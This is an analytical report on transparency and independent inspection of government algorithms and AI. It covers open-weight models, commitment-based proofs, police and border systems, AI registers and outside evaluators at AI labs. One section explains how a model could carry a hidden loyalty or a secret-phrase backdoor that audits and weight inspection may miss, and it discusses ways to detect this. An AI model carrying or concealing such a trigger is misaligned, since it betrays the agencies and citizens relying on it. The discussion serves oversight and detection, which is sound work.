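Open weights also make an agency less dependent on one company, which protects it if a supplier withdraws or raises its prices. The DBS runs its model on Amazon's computers, for example, but it could move the same weights to another host. Open weights don't protect an agency against an order from its own government. In early 2026 the US government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Defense Department disagreed about how the military could use it, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts.

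The main argument for using closed models is that the best ones tend to perform better, and even a small gap can matter. If an open model omitted an important fact from 3% of its summaries and a closed model from 2%, an office that summarizes 50,000 letters a year would produce 500 more faulty summaries with the open model.

A model's size can also be an obstacle. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, has about a trillion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the Qwen model whose neurons Cammarata examined. Few town halls own the hardware for a model that large, though they could rent it.

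Open weights also let an attacker test inputs in advance. Someone who wanted a favourable summary of their letter could try many wordings on their own copy of the model and send the agency only the version that worked.

American officials worry most about where open models come from, because many of the best are Chinese. In November 2026 the chairs of two congressional committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that firms choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to adapt. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and to have suppliers list the AI components in their products.

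The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to remove from telephone networks. It warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model until nobody knows its origin, and that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. The second risk is serious, but it applies to any model the agency did not train. An auditor can at least examine the file of an open Chinese model, whereas outsiders can see only the answers of a closed American one. The concern that claimants' letters might reach Beijing is weaker if the agency runs the model on its own computers.

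The chairs also found that the United States had no competitive open model at the price and performance buyers wanted. If federal agencies had to buy open-weight models and the ban on foreign AI in GSA's March draft took effect, they would therefore have few models to choose from. Congress is trying to give them more options. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models.

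For these reasons, an absolute requirement would be premature. A government could instead require any agency that wants a closed model for important decisions to test at least one open model on the same cases and publish both results. If the open model performed about as well, the agency would have little reason to buy the closed one. If it performed much worse, the public would know what the agency gained by giving up outside inspection of the weights.

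### Could a government's model serve someone else?

A minister who wanted officials across the country to favour a friend's company would have to tell many people, and one of them might refuse or call a newspaper. If a single model reads every bid, whoever trains or instructs it can favour that company in every office with one change. The model's developer could do this for its own benefit, or an official could order it. The model might score certain bids slightly higher or leave complaints about one politician out of its summaries, and nobody would see anything odd in a single case.

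How easily an inspector could find such a loyalty depends on where someone put it. If it is in the agency's instructions, anyone can read it once the agency publishes them. If it is in the supplier's instructions, the agency has to ask for those. If someone added it by retraining a public model, an auditor can compare the altered weights with the originals. A loyalty from the original training is the hardest to find. An auditor could submit the same bid 1,000 times under different company names and compare the scores, but this would miss a preference that appears only when a bid contains a secret phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even the weights may not reveal such a trigger.

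GSA's March draft required suppliers to disclose, on request, known biases in their models, including commercial, political and personal ones. A dishonest supplier would not admit its model's biases, but it would risk more by giving a false answer than by saying nothing. The government's right to test models with its own questions is more useful, particularly because the draft lets it keep those questions secret.

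These measures are much weaker against an official who controls the testing. The draft requires models to be neutral, but its only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A test designed mainly to detect support for it could miss a bias in the opposite direction. The supplier's documents would stay confidential, and the government would not have to show anyone its tests. A court of audit or another body outside the official's control would need the right to run its own tests. Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could also look for loyalties introduced in a model's original training.

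Records of results are another check, because a model's hidden loyalty matters only if it changes results. An agency that scores bids with a model could give the bids for a random sample of contracts to people who haven't seen the scores, or to a model from a different supplier, and publish how often they would have chosen another winner. Losing bidders would have good reason to read those figures, and many could afford an expert to check them.

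## When is inspection behind closed doors enough?

If a police force published tomorrow's patrol map, burglars could use it to avoid patrols. An agency that cannot safely publish such information can still give outsiders controlled access. New York's crime laboratory showed its DNA program to a defence expert, and Amsterdam ran reporters' tests on records it could not release. Some scholars think private checks can replace publication for most government systems.

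### Do people need to see the system, or only the reasons?

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets people see what the government holds and does, from "reasoned transparency", which requires officials to justify their actions. American law requires some of each, but in their view it never requires an agency to show everything. An agency can therefore use a model that nobody can read, as long as it can defend choosing that model.

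On this account, someone who challenges a decision should get the data the agency held about them, the model's error rate on test cases, and evidence that the program ran correctly. The agency must also reveal and justify what the model predicts. A supplier can rarely call what the model predicts a trade secret, because it is the government's own goal. Judges can read confidential material in private, and outside experts can review a model under a non-disclosure agreement.

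In one example, the US government listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet, Alaska, as endangered, relying on a statistical model that gave them a 26% chance of dying out within 100 years. The state of Alaska objected that officials had picked this model from many without explaining why. The judge did not ask for the data or a rerun of the model, and sided with the government because independent scientists had reviewed the model and it fitted the recorded decline.

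The case shows how American courts behave, but it is a poor guide to how an agency should treat individuals. Unlike a benefit claimant, Alaska had its own scientists to review the model. Coglianese and Lehr also expect error rates to cause little trouble, because agencies adopt machine learning for its accuracy. Yet about two in three of the people Rotterdam's model flagged had probably done nothing wrong, and a single error rate for Amsterdam's model would have hidden the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

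### How to prove that everyone got the same rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, makes a more technical argument that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding an agency to account. It is not sufficient because a reader can't tell whether the published program produced a particular decision. Programs that use random numbers add another problem. The US State Department awards some visas by lottery, and in 2011 it cancelled a draw because a programming error had taken about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. Even with correct code, an official could repeat the draw until a friend won, and the published code would not reveal it.

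Publication is not necessary, they argue, because cryptography can show that an agency applied one fixed rule to everybody while the rule stays secret. The method uses commitments, the sealed envelopes that Swiss Post's voting system relied on:

1. Before deciding any case, the agency commits to its rule and publishes the commitment.
2. In each case, it commits to the person's data and to the result.
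3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which convinces readers that the sealed rule turns those data into that result but tells them nothing else.
4. The agency opens the envelope with a person's data for that person. A court can order it to open the one with the rule.

For a lottery, the agency also commits to a secret starting number and later combines it with a number nobody controls, such as the result of a public draw, so it can't rerun the lottery to get a better outcome.

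Suppose the housing office's score gives 3 points for each change of income and 2 for living alone, and the office wants to keep these weights secret. Using the random numbers 5 and 4, it publishes

C₁ = g³ × h⁵ and C₂ = g² × h⁴

One claimant lives alone and has had two changes of income. Anyone who knows this can combine the commitments in the same proportions:

C₁² × C₂ = g⁸ × h¹⁴

The result is a commitment to the claimant's score, 8. The office tells the claimant the numbers 8 and 14, and the claimant checks that they match the commitment. If the office had secretly given the claimant 13 points, it could not find a number to pair with 8 that matched the commitment, unless it held a trapdoor like the one in Swiss Post's system.

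Two claimants who compared scores could still work out the weights. Someone who lives alone and has had one change scores 5, so a change must be worth 3. To prevent this, the office can prove that the score reaches the limit for a check without revealing the score. If the score is 8 and the limit is 6, the difference is 2, which is 10 in binary, and the office commits to those two digits. It then proves that each digit is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. A number built from such digits can't be negative, so the score must be at least 6.

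The method would detect an exception that an official made for a friend or an enemy, but not an unfair rule or wrong data. A score that added ten points for speaking Turkish would pass as long as the office added them for every Turkish speaker. Glenn Rodríguez's parole score could have come with a valid proof, because the program may have applied its formula correctly to a wrong input. Somebody independent still has to read the rule and check the records.

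### What private inspectors can miss

An agency can choose a friendly auditor, give an honest one too little money, or ignore what the auditor reports. People whom no agency had chosen helped expose several faults. Refused applicants called Civio about BOSCO, and three cryptographers working from a leaked copy found the Swiss Post flaw that earlier audits had missed. Controlled access shuts such people out unless the agency picks them, so an agency should limit it to the parts of a system that would do harm if made public, which in policing can be quite small.

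PredPol, a crime prediction program, divided cities into small squares and chose some for police to visit each day. Its founders had published their method, and in 2016 the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran it on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

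*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) draws on others' work to explain how police records can skew a model's predictions. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and police patrol the first more heavily, recording half of its crimes but only a quarter of those in the second. The records show 50 crimes in the first district and 25 in the second, so the program sends the patrols back to the first. The next month's records show the same difference and seem to confirm the prediction.

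The inspector general for the Los Angeles police answered to a civilian commission, not to the police chief. In March 2019 the inspector general reported publicly that the available data could not show whether the crime-prediction software PredPol worked. The review also found that nearly half of the people on a separate list of "chronic offenders" had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police ended the programme behind that list within weeks. A year later they dropped PredPol, citing cost.

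Reporters at The Markup later compared 23,631 old predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. Neither they nor the Oakland researchers needed a current patrol map, so a police force could keep that map secret for a month and publish everything else.

### VeriPol

In 2018 Spain's National Police began nationwide use of VeriPol, a program that estimated from the wording of a robbery report whether the report was false. Its developers, one of them a police officer, had published their method. They trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015, about half of them false, and found that it classified 91% correctly. Signs of a false report included plenty of detail about the stolen goods and little about the attacker.

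This accuracy would look much worse if false reports were rarer in ordinary police work. Suppose one report in ten is false and VeriPol correctly classifies 91% of both false and genuine reports. Of 1,000 reports, it flags 91 of the 100 false ones and 81 of the 900 genuine ones, so nearly half of the reports it flags are genuine. The police counted a case as a success if they closed it after questioning the complainant, but a real victim who feels disbelieved may also withdraw a report.

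Civio reported in 2025 that the police had stopped using VeriPol in October 2024 because its results had no validity in court. No independent body is known to have published a test of how it performed in police stations during its six years of use. The police had some reason to keep the model's details secret, since a liar who knew them could add a description of an attacker to avoid being flagged. But they could have published how often flagged people turned out to be honest without helping anyone do this.

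### Border and visa screening

The British Home Office used to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, based partly on a secret list of nationalities. The independent chief inspector of borders examined the sorting in 2017 and warned publicly that the color rating could in effect decide the application. But the inspector could not stop the program, and the Home Office kept it until August 2020, when it dropped it in response to a lawsuit by JCWI, a migrants' rights charity.

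Another Home Office program recommends which migrants officials should take action against. The campaign group Privacy International obtained partly blacked-out manuals for it in 2024, after about a year of requests. According to the manuals, officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without giving a reason. An auditor who tested only the model's accuracy would have missed this difference.

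The EU plans to use a system called ETIAS, scheduled to launch in late 2026, to screen travellers who don't need a visa. The law lists the facts that ETIAS risk profiles may use, including age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. Officials keep the combinations secret, because a trafficker who knew them could choose travellers who don't match. A board of fundamental rights experts reviews the profiles and publishes an annual report, but it can only advise.

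### What does the EU AI Act keep from the public?

The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems, but police, migration and border authorities register theirs in a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even these entries leave out the description of the system's inputs and logic, as well as the authority's summary of how the system may affect people's rights. When one of these authorities builds a system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see them.

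The inspectors have considerable powers on paper. Member states must give the job to the data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which can demand the documents and the training and test data. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests based on the data and documents have failed to settle the question. Examining data before code makes sense for a model like Rotterdam's, where the data was more informative than the code, but it is the wrong order for a program that applies fixed rules, because a few lines of code may answer the question immediately.

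The Act gives the AI components of ETIAS and the EU's other large border databases until the end of 2030 to comply. It does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security.

### Intelligence and military targeting

From 2006 a secret American court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of most phone calls in the country. Analysts were allowed to search them only using numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. The judges relied on the NSA's own account of how its system worked. In January 2009 the government admitted that the system compared each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard. The court tightened the rules, but the public learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013.

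The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, then examined the programme with access to secret files. In 2014 it reported, without revealing any targets, that the programme had no adequate legal basis. The board also found no threat to the United States where the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. But in January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, including Edward Felten, a co-author of *Accountable Algorithms*. That left the board with too few members to start new investigations.

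The public usually learns even less about military targeting. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample and found the program wrong in about 10% of cases, or about 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No outside inspector has published a finding that could settle the dispute.

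Some military test results need protection. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers recognised a tank 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. An enemy could use the snow figure in its planning. A Pentagon office tests weapons independently of the people who buy them and reports to Congress. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46.

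### What AI companies let outside evaluators see

AI companies have recently agreed unusually detailed terms for closed inspection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic wanted to be accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

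| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May see | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| May publish | Its findings, with no company veto | Two reports, using what staff said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Findings about released models only |
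| Company may redact | Sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, which the company interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three groups may say publicly when redactions affect their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers therefore know the conclusion and know that they can't check it. The assessment was fairly small. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and Anthropic didn't pay for it.

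METR could also compare what the company told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public risk report said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just under two and said it could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

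A month before the new terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The published disagreements are some evidence against capture. But SE Gyges also objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and the new terms don't change that. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but bank examiners get their authority from the law.

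OpenAI's terms are narrower, although chief executive Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had limited the assignment to "one part of one model's training".

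If the public gets only a shortened report on an intelligence agency's use of AI, the inspector could still give the full text to a parliamentary committee. Its members could then judge whether the agency had cut passages to protect secrets or to avoid embarrassment. This would copy a term of OpenAI's assessment pilot with Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if the public gets a shortened one.

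### When does closed inspection deserve trust?

Inspectors need to be independent of the agency. A parliament or court should appoint them for a fixed term, with a budget that the agency can't cut and protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding. The American oversight board had access and expertise but lost its quorum in a day.

Inspectors also need full access, which means choosing their own cases, running the system on real records and talking to staff without needing the agency's permission. The judges who supervised the NSA had legal authority but relied for more than two years on a false description. If the agency refuses a request, inspectors should be able to say so publicly.

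Inspection behind closed doors is enough only if someone can stop the system. Since 2024, the Dutch committee that supervises the intelligence services has been able to halt some of their cyber operations. If a government won't give an inspector this power, it could at least require a minister who overrules the inspector to explain the decision to parliament in writing. Such a rule might have ended the British visa program sooner, which continued for three years after the inspector's warning.

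Finally, the inspectors should publish a verdict with error rates, and state what they left out and whether it affected their conclusion. For Maven, they could announce, without mentioning snow, whether the software met the army's standard. They should also accept complaints and proposed tests from anyone, and run the good tests on the secret system. A robbery victim whom VeriPol had wrongly flagged could then have reported the error to them.

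## Which government systems do present laws open to view, and does it work?

A robbery victim can complain about VeriPol only after learning that the police used it. People often learn such things from a leak or a reporter, because few governments have to tell them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Only 18% (about 24 countries) required disclosure of the government's own algorithms, the weakest result among the policies tracked, while 58% had some policy on AI transparency in general.

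### Which systems do the rules pick out?

Canada ties disclosure to the harm a decision could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must fill in a questionnaire before using a system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels applies. The effects of decisions range from brief and reversible at level I to permanent at level IV. The department must publish the questionnaire results at every level. At level II and above, it must also tell applicants that a computer program is involved, have a qualified expert review the system, and publish the review or a summary. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

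The EU's AI Act lists high-risk purposes, including assessing who qualifies for public benefits. Systems used for these purposes go into a public database, although police, migration and border authorities use a closed section. These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a benefits score, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026).

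American federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) explains that agencies have to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for uses that are in operation and that they classify as high-impact. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

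Britain's transparency standard became compulsory for central government departments in 2024. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022, but joining it is largely voluntary.

| Rules | What triggers disclosure | What the public sees | Main exemptions | Is code included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A program makes or assists a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests | Impact assessment; from level II, a notice and an expert review or summary | Simple statutory rules, the tax agency, national security systems, unmodified systems from before April 2020 | Yes in the 2023 text, for most code the government owns; officials proposed deleting this in 2024 |
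| EU AI Act | The purpose is on the high-risk list | Provider, purpose, and a short description of the data and logic | Police, migration and border entries are closed; defence and national security are outside the Act | No |
| US inventories | Any AI use; fuller answers if it is high-impact | Purpose, outputs and stage; for high-impact uses, also risks, safeguards and appeals | Defense Department and intelligence agencies; common commercial tools appear only in agency-wide answers | Only a link, if the code is already public |
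| UK standard | A tool significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or deals with the public directly | A short summary, then details of the tool, its data, risks and human review | National security, and information that departments could refuse to release on request | Not required |
| Dutch register | Mainly algorithms that affect people, largely at each body's discretion | Purpose, legal basis, data, human role and a description of how it works | Information that the Open Government Act protects | Not required |

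Canada's rules would cover two of the housing office's three programs. The calculator would be exempt, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* leaves out programs that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from a regulation. The review score and the letter assistant would be covered, because the guide specifically mentions scores about clients and summaries that officers use to decide eligibility.

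An American agency could keep the review score out of the high-impact category by arguing that an inspector, not the score, decides what happens to a claim. If the letter assistant were an ordinary commercial chatbot, it might appear only as a "yes" in a separate file that records whether each agency uses such tools to summarise documents.

In Europe, the review score might not count as AI. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, note that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a method outside the Act's definition. The guidelines are not binding, but an agency that wanted to avoid registration could cite them.

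These gaps would leave out several systems that caused trouble. BOSCO applied conditions from a regulation, so the Canadian guide would probably exempt it despite its errors. The French family benefits score is a logistic regression. The Dutch childcare model belonged to a tax authority, and Canada's tax agency is outside the directive because of the law that set it up. The British test avoids the first two problems because it depends on how a tool affects the public, whatever method the tool uses.

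### How Canada came to drop code, or nearly

Canada's rules went further on source code than the other four. An early draft of the government's guidance, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, told departments to publish all the code for their automated decision systems. A department that wanted to withhold code needed a board's approval and had to publish its reasons, unless the system was classified as secret.

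The directive was narrower. It covered only custom code that the government owned, and exempted code that processed highly sensitive data or that the access to information law would protect. It also required departments to decide on "appropriate access restrictions" for the code they released, so a department could comply without letting everyone read it.

In autumn 2024, officials proposed removing the requirement to release source code. Their stated reason, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was that the government no longer had to release any other source code. They did not mention security, suppliers' secrets or the risk of people gaming the system. Consistency is a weak reason, since the public has a much stronger interest in a program that refuses permits than in one that books meeting rooms. It is unclear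 whether the revised directive dropped the requirement.

The same review would have improved other kinds of openness. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled a system. For a model such as Rotterdam's, these records could reveal more than the code. But the draft did not require departments to publish them.

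Rules that cover source code are rare elsewhere too. France lets anyone request it, and Idaho opens the records behind its pretrial scores to the public. According to Adams and colleagues, Colombia adopted a directive in September 2025 that provides for access to source code or a meaningful explanation. That wording might allow an agency to give the explanation and withhold the code.

### New York City's one-page bill

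In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of New York's city council, introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish on their websites the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. Agencies would also have had to let people enter their own data and see the result.

The city's technology department objected that published code would expose security weaknesses and help people game the systems. Companies worried about their trade secrets. In December 2017 the council passed a rewritten bill that set up a task force to recommend how agencies should explain their systems. The law did not require anyone to follow the recommendations or to give the task force proprietary information. The task force spent its first months arguing about whether a spreadsheet was an automated decision system. It reported in November 2019, and no agency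 had to publish code as a result.

The opponents' criticism of the drafting had merit. The bill made no exception for police systems whose details would help criminals, and "targeting services" could describe almost any program a city runs. But the bill required too little disclosure for systems that learn from data, because an agency could have published a risk score's code and withheld the weights.

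The bill's requirement to let people test a system was better than its requirement to disclose the code. Testing would have worked for both fixed rules and learned models, and a supplier could have allowed it without revealing its code. An agency might have needed to limit the number of tries to prevent gaming. The council dropped both requirements.

New York also lacked a list of the systems the bill would have affected, so nobody could say what the bill would cost or which exceptions it needed. A city law passed in 2022 made agencies report their algorithmic tools every year, and those reports would have made the earlier law easier to write.

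### How much do the registers leave out?

Canada released a federal AI register in November 2025, separate from its directive and covering many systems that make no decisions about people. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries by counting their contents and coding their descriptions. The entries covered only 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Government staff were the main users of 86% of the systems, but a tool that only officials use can still affect the public. For example, one entry describes software that helps border officers flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 collections of personal data.

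About a quarter of the Canadian entries did not specify the data the system used. Entries rarely explained how the department trained its staff to interpret results or recognise mistakes, and many did not mention possible errors. The researchers studied only the register, so a department may have trained its staff well without recording it there.

Other countries' lists have similar gaps. Peljto and colleagues cite research that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of Dutch entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the 1,507 entries in the Dutch register with 168 Dutch systems in a European collection and could confirm only nine matches. Some systems probably appear in both under different names, but a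 list that includes every important system should have produced more matches.

Das and Guha also compared what governments ask agencies to report, using 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Nearly every register gave a system's name and the body responsible for it. Only the American inventory had a field for how people could appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones had fields for risks. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 kinds of information the researchers looked for, but agencies had filled in only 55% of the applicable fields on average.

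Germany has no federal AI register that agencies must join. Peljto and colleagues turned a published proposal for one into a checklist and used it to audit two existing websites. One site, a catalogue of AI in the federal administration, described 115 active systems in May 2026. Its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the researchers examined. The other site listed 1,305 projects, mostly from research and industry, and published nothing about their risks. The checklist gives equal weight to a missing logo and a missing rights assessment, so the individual gaps are more informative than the total scores.

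Australia asks each agency for a statement about its overall use of AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025 and found statements from 101 of them. The median statement was 498 words and required college-level reading ability. All of the statements discussed compliance with rules, but only 41% defined AI.

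A language model that graded the statements found none that used simple enough words. The test was strict, since the model flagged words such as "assess" and "prepare", and other Australian government documents did only slightly better. A more basic problem is that claimants cannot learn from a statement about a whole agency which program scored their claim.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact?

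The American rules depend on labels that agencies give their own systems. Das and colleagues tested how stable these labels are by linking entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories, which grew from 710 to 3,611 entries. The government had not given each system the same ID number from year to year, so the researchers matched names and descriptions, partly by hand. They could follow 1,332 uses from 2024 to 2025.

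Of these, agencies had classified 272 in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later 44 of them, about one in six, were no longer in the top category, and agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. The rules did not require agencies to explain the change for 28 of the 44, and agencies gave no explanation for 18 of those 28. Other reclassified or borderline uses needed a written reason. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that group, repeating the official definition and saying that the system did not meet it.

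Some of the 44 changes may be right, because the definition changed and agencies may have been too cautious before. But one label is very hard to defend. PATTERN, the risk score that affects which federal prisoners can leave early, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Each inventory also replaces the one before, so information can disappear. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs stated for nearly all its uses whether they involved personal data. In 2025 it left that question blank for all 159 uses for which it had to give an answer. The Justice Department went from no answers to a full set. Whether the public learned about personal data therefore depended more on the agency than on the system. The government could solve part of this problem by giving every system a permanent number and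 keeping the old answers beside the new ones.

### Has a register entry ever exposed a fault?

There is no well-known case of a register entry alone revealing an error in a program. Design documents revealed one in BOSCO, and a reading of the code revealed one in New York's DNA software. Most register entries could not have revealed such errors. An accurate entry for BOSCO would have stated that it compared applicants' details with government records to see who qualified for the discount, so a widowed pensioner could have read it without learning why the program had refused her.

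Entries can also go out of date, as the one for Amsterdam's Smart Check did. The agency that owns a system usually writes its entry, and nobody independent has to check it.

Entries have also exposed a different kind of fault, where an agency has not done what it should. The Department of Homeland Security listed a tool for screening job applicants as already in use and wrote that it would identify the potential impacts in a later assessment, which shows that it started using the tool before assessing the risks. Das and colleagues found that agencies had left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of the high-impact systems in operation. People found these failings without seeing any code, but readers still do not know whether the screening tool rejects good applicants.

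### What registers are good for

Defenders of registers can reply that an entry is meant only as a starting point. People making a freedom of information request have to describe the records they want, which is difficult if they don't know that a system exists. When two law professors asked American agencies about predictive tools, many replied that they had no relevant records. An agency would find it harder to say that if its own register entry named the tool, the supplier and the date of the last assessment.

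Suppose the housing office registers its review score as a statistical model that ranks claims by the chance of an error, with a contact address and a note that the office tested it in March. A reporter can then ask for the March test results by group, the list of inputs and the weights. If the office refuses, the reporter can appeal its refusal to release a specific document. Blank fields are useful too, because they show the reporter what else to ask about.

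A public register works only if its entries are specific. In the American file on commercial tools, 37 of 45 agencies listed Microsoft Copilot, but the file does not describe any individual use. Someone who wanted to know whether Copilot had summarised their disability claim would have to start by asking which offices used it. Knowing the name of a supplier's program also does not help if the agency has no legal right to the program's records.

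Registers may do more good inside government than outside it. The Dutch research that Peljto and colleagues review found that the entries were of limited use to watchdogs, but that filling them in made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what law allowed it and how they managed its risks. The researcher called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Having to name the person responsible for a model may also show an office that it hasn't made anyone responsible.

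Critics worry that a register can make a government look accountable without changing anything. They note that the first city registers, in Amsterdam and Helsinki, listed mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. These omissions are a good reason to make registration compulsory for the systems that matter most, and to have someone outside the agency check for missing ones. The case for having no register is weaker, because critics could point out the omissions only after the cities had published their lists.

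The easiest improvement would be to link each entry to the system's latest test results. Peljto and colleagues found that the Dutch standard, a shared standard for European cities, and the German proposal all lack a field for attaching technical documentation of a model or its data. If the Dutch register had required a link to test results and Amsterdam had kept it up to date, readers of the Smart Check entry could have seen that the pilot's results contradicted it.
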